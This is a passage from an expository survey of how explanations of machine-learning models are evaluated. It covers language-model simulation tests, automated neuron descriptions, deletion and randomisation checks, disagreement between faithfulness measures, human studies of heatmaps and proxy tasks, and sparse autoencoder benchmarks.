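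A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared kinds of explanation for models that answered questions about short passages. Given an explanation, a language model tried to predict the answering model's responses to other questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, and the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17. Reasons the model gave after answering added three to four points, and the most influential single word made almost no difference.

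Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning again came from information about the passage. Reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on average for other models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage discussed an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question was when the Eastern office was founded, so this fact was enough to predict that the model would decline to answer, and it would have helped to predict the response of any careful reader.

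The predictor can also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test cases where the classifier was right half the time. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the categories. Always giving the true answer would have scored 50%, so the models must also have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations changed most predictions very little.

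One possible remedy is to tell the predictor not to do this. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning that the other model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer will not work. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally went down.

Another remedy is to hide the category names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the predictor needs the explanation to work out what the category means. Poché and colleagues showed that explanations can then score well by revealing the name. They tested an "explanation" that gave only the real name of the predicted category and nothing about how the classifier worked, and it scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with. They recommend including such a baseline in future tests,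 along with more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

Even without these shortcuts, a model is a poor substitute for a person if the claim is about human understanding. A computer could use a printout of a neural network's weights to predict every output, so the printout would get a perfect score for simulation, although no loan officer could learn anything from it. A model may also easily apply rules that would take a person an extra 20 seconds to follow. And a test that records only a model's predictions cannot show whether an explanation makes people much more confident without making them more accurate. Models are the right participants when AI agents will use the explanations, as in automated audits. Otherwise, researchers could use models to screen many explanations and then test the best ones on people.

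### Scoring descriptions of a model's internal units

Mechanistic interpretability needs automation even more, because a large language model can have millions of internal units to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists automation as one of six main directions in the field. In a common method, one language model reads passages that make a unit active and writes a short description of what the passages share. A second model uses only this description to predict how active the unit will be on each word of a new passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

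Suppose the description is "words about lending", and the test passage is "the bank raised its mortgage rate":

| | the | bank | raised | its | mortgage | rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.99, so the description looks excellent. Another passage contains the words "sat on the river bank". If the unit also has an activity of 6 for this "bank" but the second model predicts 0, the correlation over both passages falls to 0.85. The description was too narrow, but only a passage about a river could reveal this. As with the apartment prices, the result depends on whether the test includes cases where a wrong explanation would fail.

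In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe more than 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and to score the descriptions. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly.

Even a perfect score would show only that the description captures when a unit is active. To predict the model's behaviour, someone also needs to know what effect the unit has. Karvonen and colleagues, whose agents gained nothing from sparse autoencoders, also examined the output of a tool that describes internal activity in free text. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

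## Scoring explanations without people

A test in which one language model predicts another's output involves no people. Functionally grounded evaluation also does without people, using a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Because the measure is a proxy, Doshi-Velez and Kim say that experiments with people should already have validated it, except when the method is immature or such experiments would be unethical.

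Suppose experiments had shown that loan officers follow short sets of rules more reliably than long ones. A researcher could then present a method that finds shorter sets with the same accuracy, or more accurate sets of the same length, without testing loan officers again.

The condition matters less when a claim is only about how well an explanation matches the model. Many papers make such claims. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% claimed to test whether explanations matched the model, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88% of them.

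Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed a formal measure or a variant of one. They sorted the measures into 41 groups, including these six:

| What the measure does | Publications proposing a version |
|---|---|
| Compares the explanation with a known answer | 119 |
| Deletes or alters the features that the explanation ranks highest | 75 |
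| Counts the parts of the explanation | 51 |
| Compares a simple surrogate's outputs with the model's | 34 |
| Checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations | 19 |
| Randomises the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes | 5 |

These numbers show how often researchers invented a version of each measure, not how often they used it. The review also did not test the measures against each other.

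### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness to the model is separate from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a sensible-looking heatmap can come from a sound model and a faithful explanation, or from a flawed model and an explanation that hides the flaw. An odd-looking heatmap may mean that the model is flawed or that the explanation is wrong.

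People can't tell whether an explanation, such as a heatmap, describes a model accurately just by looking at it. If a chart lists postcodes as a major factor in a loan model's decisions, a loan officer may well reject the model, even if it never used postcodes. Measures of faithfulness test for this kind of error by comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour. Measures of size and stability do not, so they can give a good score to an explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

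To see how the measures work, suppose a model computes $f = 3a + 2b + 0.5c$, and we want to explain its output of 5.5 when $a = b = c = 1$. A natural feature attribution scores $a$ at 3, $b$ at 2 and $c$ at 0.5.

### Size, agreement and stability

The simplest measures are counts. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ones: the number of non-zero weights in a linear model ($\|\beta\|_0$), the number of splits in a decision tree, and the number of clusters in a clustering. For sparse autoencoders, researchers count how many features are active at once.

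For feature attributions, a common measure is how widely the scores $\phi_j$ are spread:

$$\text{complexity} = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

A lower complexity means a simpler explanation. The scores 3, 2 and 0.5 have a complexity of about 0.92. An explanation that gave all 5.5 points to $a$ would have a complexity of 0, the best possible value, although it would omit the effect of $b$.

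Models of the same size can also differ in how easy they are to read. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees that classify iris flowers, each with three splits and two mistakes. The first split in one tree already sorts most of the flowers correctly, while the other tree sorts them badly at first and corrects this with later splits. Another of their examples estimates a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with both features standardised. The formula has only two coefficients, but it implies that the heavier of two equally tall children is younger, which could easily confuse a reader who knows that heavier children are usually older.

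Agreement measures apply when the explanation is itself a model $g$, such as a small tree that imitates a neural network. If the outputs are categories, the measure is the share of cases on which $g$ and $f$ agree. If they are numbers, researchers often use

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. A value of 1 means that $g$ reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than always giving the average.

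In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) extend this to explanations that are not models. For SHAP, they collect one feature's scores from many training cases, average the scores of cases with similar values of that feature, and join the averages into a curve. Adding up the curves for all the features gives a predictor $g$, which they test on new cases. They fit only an overall level to the model's outputs, so a good result must come from the explanation.

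They compared SHAP with partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of one feature. When the features were unrelated, the plots did slightly better, as Selbæk and Hammer had proved they should. On real data, where features tend to be related, SHAP did best. So a ranking of methods from one dataset may not hold on another.

Adding up curves leaves out interactions between features. If a loan model predicts a higher risk only when two problems occur together, $g$ may reproduce it badly even though the SHAP scores for each applicant are correct. High agreement can also mislead. If postcode is closely correlated with income, a surrogate that uses postcode can reproduce the outputs of a model that uses income, and readers would draw the wrong conclusion about why the bank refuses applicants.

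Stability measures look for the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

A rejected applicant would reasonably distrust reasons that changed completely when their income changed by one pound. But an explanation that is the same for every applicant is perfectly stable and gives none of them any information about their own case. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly because the decision does. Under the IBM rules, for example, an applicant with 25 accounts in good standing and 60% of their credit in use passes with an external estimate of 70 and fails with 69.

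### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. In images, the features are usually pixels or patches. The score is the area under the curve of outputs, so lower is better. For $n$ features and outputs $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$,

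$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_{k-1} + s_k}{2}$$

Insertion is the same test in reverse. It starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with another. Suppose ranking P removes $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order, and ranking Q removes $c$, $b$ and $a$. The table shows what happens when zero replaces every removed feature, and when $a$ instead gets its average value in the data, which happens to be 1:

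| Replacement | Ranking | Outputs after removing 0, 1, 2 and 3 features | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for all three | P | 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | **1.92** |
| Zero for all three | Q | 5.5, 5.0, 3.0, 0 | 3.58 |
| Average for $a$, zero for $b$ and $c$ | P | 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 3.0 | 4.42 |
| Average for $a$, zero for $b$ and $c$ | Q | 5.5, 5.0, 3.0, 3.0 | **4.08** |

P wins when the replacement value is zero, and Q wins when $a$ is replaced by its average. The model, the case and the rankings are the same both times, so the different result comes from the replacement value.

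Both replacements are defensible. Setting $a$ to zero tests how much the output depends on $a$ being present at all. Setting it to its average tests how much of the output comes from what is unusual about this case, and here the value of $a$ is ordinary. But zero is not always neutral. One feature in the FICO data is the number of months since the applicant last missed a payment, so a zero would mean that they missed one this month.

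*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes other options, such as taking the value from another case or using only values that are realistic given the rest of the input. Attribution methods must make the same choice when calculating scores, which is one reason they contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, first released in 2022. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

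Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the problem arises for linear models in general. Methods that use both a feature's weight and its value score best when the deletion test replaces removed features with zeros, while methods that use only the weights score best when the test adds random noise to the features instead. For example, a feature with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1 contributes only 0.3 to the output, so setting it to zero has little effect, but adding noise to it can still change the output a great deal.

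They also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and many kinds of replacement, including grey patches, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings varied widely with the replacement. The insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was very unlike the network's training photographs. A method could therefore score well by quickly making a strange image look normal, even if it didn't find what mattered in the original.

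Replacements that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images. For most kinds of replacement, the network still gave an object label high confidence when the replacement filled the entire image, so the information was not really gone.

Deletion can also miss features that matter. If two features carry the same information, removing one may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses both. Some researchers retrain the model after deleting features so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it, but the retrained model may work differently from the one they wanted to explain.

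### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their heatmaps should have differed from those of properly trained networks.

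Plain gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, changed substantially in these tests. The heatmaps from a variant called guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. An outline of a bird can look like a good explanation of why a network recognised a bird, even if the outline depends little on what the network learned.

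The results for some other methods depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after they had randomised several layers. But the plus and minus signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once. The researchers therefore found that the heatmaps were similar when they ignored the signs, but almost unrelated when they included them.

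Later researchers accepted the reasoning but questioned what the test could show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced clearly different heatmaps for a random network. The task may therefore partly explain its earlier failure. In ordinary photographs, the object a network should name is often the most prominent one, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar heatmaps.

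Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, random noise gets an excellent score because two unrelated patterns of noise have nothing in common, which gives noisy methods an advantage over clean ones. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake in a photograph, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In their own deletion-style test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had done better under randomisation.

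The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it on a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between heatmaps as a sign that they show what the model sees. That inference is too strong, given Binder and colleagues' result about noise. A clear failure is informative, because a method whose heatmaps stay the same when every weight is random cannot help anyone debug the trained network on that task. A pass shows only that the heatmap depends on something that changed, and small differences between methods that pass don't justify ranking them.

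### Known answers in synthetic data

The most common approach in Dembinsky and colleagues' review is to compare an explanation with a known answer. A researcher generates data in which chosen features $T$ determine the outcome, trains a model on it, and checks whether the set of features $E$ named by the explanation is the same. One measure is their overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E \cup T|}$$

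The researcher who creates a synthetic dataset knows which features determine the outcome, but a model trained on it may use others. Suppose that only income and debt determine who repays a loan, and that the data also include a postcode score that closely tracks income. A model could use debt and the postcode score and be almost as accurate as one that used income and debt. A faithful explanation would name debt and the postcode score. It shares one feature with the intended answer, out of three distinct features across the two, so its overlap is 1/3. An explanation that wrongly named income and debt would score 1.

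Better data can reduce this problem. In the images with a digit and a shape, the researchers could vary the two objects independently. A network that names the shape correctly must then rely on the shape, although it might use only one corner of it.

Another option is to explain a model whose formula is known, such as $3a + 2b + 0.5c$. The formula shows which features the model uses, but the deletion example shows that there may still be no single correct ranking of their importance. Also, a method that works on a short formula may fail on a large neural network.

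For real photographs and texts, researchers often ask people to mark the regions or words that justify the correct answer, then score explanations against these marks. This measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation can score badly. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the grass, while people will have marked the cow. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a heatmap which always highlights the centre of the picture can score well, because photographers tend to put their subject there.

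### When measures disagree

Even measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four yes-or-no features and an output of 20 when all four are on. They score three attributions of this output with three measures:

- **Infidelity** compares the change in output that the attribution predicts for each altered feature with the actual change, and averages the squared errors.
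- **Sufficiency** is the fall in output when only the two highest-ranked features are kept.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in output when only those two features are removed.

| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

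Each attribution scores better on one measure. The attribution that ranks features 1 and 2 highest correctly gives the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But those two features have little effect without the others, so keeping only them cuts the output from 20 to 1.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors. A list of important features can mean that the model needs those features, that they are enough for its answer, or that their scores predict what will happen when the features change. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

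Some measures disagree much more than others. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) used 17 measures to compare 13 explanation methods for models that read documents. Several measures based on removing or altering features gave strongly correlated rankings. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the other measures of faithfulness. Monotonicity scores can only be 0 or 1, and nearly all were 0 because a little noise was enough to make a method fail. Infidelity gave almost every method the same score.

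The remaining measures work in similar ways and can share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Occlusion, which hides each part of the input and records how much the output changes, scored as the most faithful method. A deletion test does nearly the same thing, so occlusion may have an advantage that has little to do with how well it explains the model.

Measures of plain-language explanations can disagree far more. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to explanations from four language models on a set of common-sense questions. On average, the measures gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The figure ranged from 36% to 54% across models.

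Researchers can test a measure by damaging an explanation on purpose and checking whether its score gets worse. When Selbæk and Hammer did this with six measures, infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation, while complexity and a related measure of sparseness gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. These two measures don't use the model, so their result is unsurprising, but it is a reason not to treat a simplicity score as evidence of overall quality.

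Developers can also train an explanation method to do well on a particular measure. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank the parts of an image by optimising approximations of the deletion and insertion scores. The method may learn to exploit the replacement value or the strange images that the test creates, so a high score on the same test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Testing it with other replacements and other measures would be more informative.

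The best measure sometimes depends on what the explanation is for. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with a version of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. This version of SHAP assigns 2 of the 4 shared points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications.

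Yet correcting the credit history or the credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A measure based on changing one factor at a time would give a more useful notice a higher score here, but it fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one alone then changes nothing, so both factors would be scored as irrelevant.

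## Whether the cheaper tests predict the real ones

A bank that cannot afford to test every explanation on its loan officers might rely on formal scores or on experiments with crowd workers. This makes sense only if those results indicate how the officers would do. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted the three kinds of evaluation to inform each other, and they asked three questions about the links between them:

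- Which formal measures are the best proxies for which real applications?
- What must a simplified task have in common with the real task to keep its essence?
- Which qualities of an explanation should a formal measure capture, judging by how people do on simplified tasks?

### A table of tasks and methods

Their plan for answering these questions starts with the table of real tasks and methods, which they also hoped would yield working definitions of interpretability. In the small version below, which uses invented numbers, each cell shows how much an explanation improves people's decisions, in percentage points.

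| Task | Two short rules | Similar past cases | A curve for every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on a loan in two minutes | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Review an appeal in half an hour | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Audit the model for a week | 2 | 4 | 10 |

No method is best for every task, but two hidden dimensions account for all nine numbers. Suppose each task $i$ has a score $s_i$ for how much it rewards speed and a score $d_i$ for how much it rewards detail. Each method $j$ has a score $q_j$ for how quickly people can read it and a score $e_j$ for how much detail it gives. Then

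$$\text{gain}_{ij} = s_i q_j + d_i e_j$$

The loan decision scores (2, 0), the appeal (1, 1) and the audit (0, 2). The rules score (4, 1), the past cases (3, 2) and the curves (1, 5). The gain for curves in an appeal is 1 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 6.

Finding such scores from the table alone is called matrix factorisation, and websites use it to recommend films. It can also predict results that nobody has measured. If the cell for curves in appeals were empty, it could be predicted from the other two methods. Their gains in appeals are halfway between their gains in loan decisions and audits, so the missing number should be halfway between 2 and 10, which is 6.

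This saves only one experiment out of nine, but the saving is greater for larger tables. With 50 tasks, 20 methods and two hidden dimensions, 136 well-chosen experiments could in principle be enough to predict all 1,000 cells. Real results would be less regular. The two experiments with fraud analysts used the same retailer, staff and explanation methods, yet the model's score appeared to lower accuracy in one and raise it in the other. The cells also need a common unit, but researchers have measured lost revenue in one experiment, days of error in another and correct diagnoses in a third.

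To fill the table, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed public collections of real problems, each linked to experts who had agreed to test methods on those problems for pay. One collection might contain clinical cases in which the doctor has current information missing from the patient's record, and another, loan cases in which the model has to help a lawyer look for discrimination. The experiments with fraud analysts, sonographers and radiologists would fill a few scattered cells.

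Factorisation produces numbers without names, so someone also has to work out what the hidden dimensions mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed some guesses:

| | Possible factor | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scope | Whether the user wants to understand the whole model or one decision |
| Task | Incompleteness | Which part of the problem is badly specified, such as the inputs, the constraints or the costs, and how badly |
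| Task | Time | Whether the user has seconds, hours or days |
| Task | Expertise | What the user already knows and how sophisticated an explanation they expect |
| Method | Form of the cognitive chunks | Whether the basic units are raw features, named concepts or whole examples |
| Method | Number of chunks | How many there are, and whether people can handle as many examples as features |
| Method | Structure | Whether rules or hierarchies group the chunks, so that people can take in less at a time |
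| Method | Interactions | Whether the chunks simply add up or combine in less natural ways |
| Method | Uncertainty | Whether the explanation involves probabilities, and how well people understand them |

On this view, tasks from different fields can need similar explanations. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both require a quick decision about one case. A biologist exploring a large genetic dataset, by contrast, can take days and wants general patterns. The factors may also interact. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected that experts might prefer a larger model that confirms facts they already know over a smaller, more opaque one, so more chunks could sometimes be better.

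They planned to test these guesses with cheap experiments on simplified tasks, similar to the later experiments in which people followed rules about aliens. But using simplified tasks to interpret results from real ones assumes that the two agree.

### From formal scores to people's understanding

Researchers first compared existing explanation methods to see whether those with better formal scores helped people more. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had people classify photographs with the help of an AI system and heatmaps. The heatmaps were no more useful than similar training images, and on the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, people and the AI together did worse than the AI alone. The heatmaps' formal scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI did together.

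*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reports that two other teams found much the same. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps to teach people about a model, then asked them to predict its outputs. They found no clear link between the heatmaps' faithfulness scores and how well people predicted, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful heatmaps. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods by formal scores, people's performance and people's opinions, and found that the best method depended on which kind of evaluation they used.

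Faithfulness may still matter despite these results. Heatmaps also differ in clutter and complexity, so a more faithful one might do badly because it is harder to read. The methods often differed only slightly in faithfulness. People can also recognise a dog without any heatmap, so even a bad one may do little damage.

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment without these problems. They showed 200 people curves of 200 points each. A computer drew every curve as a random walk, which wanders up and down, and then added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place. Curves with an added peak were class A, and those with an added valley were class B. The random walk had similar peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one, but the heatmap did not reveal the class.

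The researchers simulated a classifier that always followed the rule instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly what a perfect heatmap would highlight. They made the other heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighting sideways. In an 85% correct heatmap, for example, 85% of the highlighted stretch covered the added peak or valley and the rest covered the curve next to it. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

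Each participant was randomly assigned one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the classifier's decision after each one, and then predicted its decisions for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Decisions predicted correctly | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
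| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Lower correctness clearly made people less accurate. People with 70% correct heatmaps were 14.6 percentage points less accurate than people with perfect ones. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% correctness, but this result was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy fell by another 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, which was significant. There was no significant fall from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

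Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70% correct, below which further errors make no difference. But people with 70% correct heatmaps were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in each of the two steps down to 70%, so a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the results just as well.

Participants differed more than the averages suggest. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With 70% or 55% correct heatmaps, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to make predictions, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

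Even successful participants did not always state the rule correctly. Of the 23 who did well with perfect heatmaps, 12 said that the classifier looked for peaks and valleys, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of the 11 who did not give the rule may have understood it but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning what the classifier did, in which case a simulation test would overstate their understanding.

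People's own opinions were even less informative. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed, although only two of 48 people could describe the rule.

This is the best evidence so far that faithfulness affects understanding, because only the position of the highlighting differed between the groups. It is weaker evidence on whether a modest advantage on a faithfulness score is worth having. Real methods may also make different kinds of errors, such as scattering highlights across the whole input, and nobody can convert a deletion test result into a percentage of overlap. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so the less correct heatmaps could have been useless or misleading.

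For counterfactual explanations, the evidence covers only how people rate them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares seven formal measures with people's judgements of quality. Only one measure correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The relationships varied between datasets, and no combination of measures predicted the ratings consistently. A formal measure could still predict how well people understand a model, since people often rate explanations highly without learning much from them.

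### From predicting a model to making decisions

People in a simulation test have to study the explanation because their task is to predict the model's output, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, suspected that this difference would make simulation tests a poor guide to decisions, and tested the same explanations in one simulation experiment and one decision-making experiment.

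Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement either by showing four meals that it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. An attentive person could catch some mistakes from either explanation, for example if the AI had confused churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce.

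In the simulation experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people made the decisions about the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw both recommendations and explanations, with one kind of explanation for half of the meals and a second kind for the other half.

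| | Similar meals | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who would prefer this version | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: people who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

The simulation test showed no difference between the explanations. When people made their own decisions, however, seeing similar meals helped them catch significantly more of the AI's mistakes than seeing lists of ingredients. People who had to predict the AI preferred the similar meals, while people who had to decide preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more, even though they caught fewer mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

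They suggest that effort explains the pattern. People found the lists harder to think about. The simulation test required them to do that thinking, and they disliked it. When they were making decisions, they may have skipped it and accepted the recommendation. A small follow-up, in which eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, fits this account. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simulation test.

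Which explanation is better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. At 75% accuracy, the figures in the table imply that people would be right about 74% of the time with similar meals and 73% with lists. If the AI were right only half the time, the gap would grow to about six points. Above 83% accuracy, people would do slightly better with lists. A simulation test that measures only how well people predict the AI would not show this.

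This simulation test was weak, so the comparison is only limited evidence against simulation tests in general. The researchers told participants the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted 75% of the AI's decisions, well above the participants' 64%. The test also had no control group that saw no explanations. A test with such a group and more cases in which the AI was wrong might have distinguished between the two explanations.

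The decision task was not very realistic either, since crowd workers judged photographs for a small payment with nothing at stake. Buçinca and colleagues count it as the real task because the system was meant for ordinary people, but people planning their own diets might pay more attention. Still, the apartment experiments support the same conclusion, since people did not estimate prices better with the version of the model they could predict best.

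### From internal measures to practical use

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to study the inside of language models have often judged them by how accurately their features reproduce the model's internal activity and by how few features are active at once. Good results on both measures don't establish that the model uses those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on synthetic data with known features. Three explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

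Scores for how well people or models can describe the features can mislead too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in March 2025 that the usual average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 and is active on 1% of words, while another scores 0.1 and is active on 50%. The plain average is 0.5. Weighted by activity, it is

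$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.50 \times 0.1}{0.01 + 0.50} \approx 0.12$$

A more direct test is whether the features help with a practical task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tasks, detection and steering. Detection is telling whether a passage contains a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering is making a model bring the concept into its answers. The paper used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model.

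For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score was

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and a zero on any part made the total zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
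|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with the feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

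Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914 for detection. The table also shows that a good result on one task may not predict a good result on the other. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

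The comparison put sparse autoencoders at some disadvantage, because most of the rival methods learned each concept from labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder finds its features without labels. The list of concepts came from automatic descriptions of the features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions were often shallow and that this partly explains the poor result.

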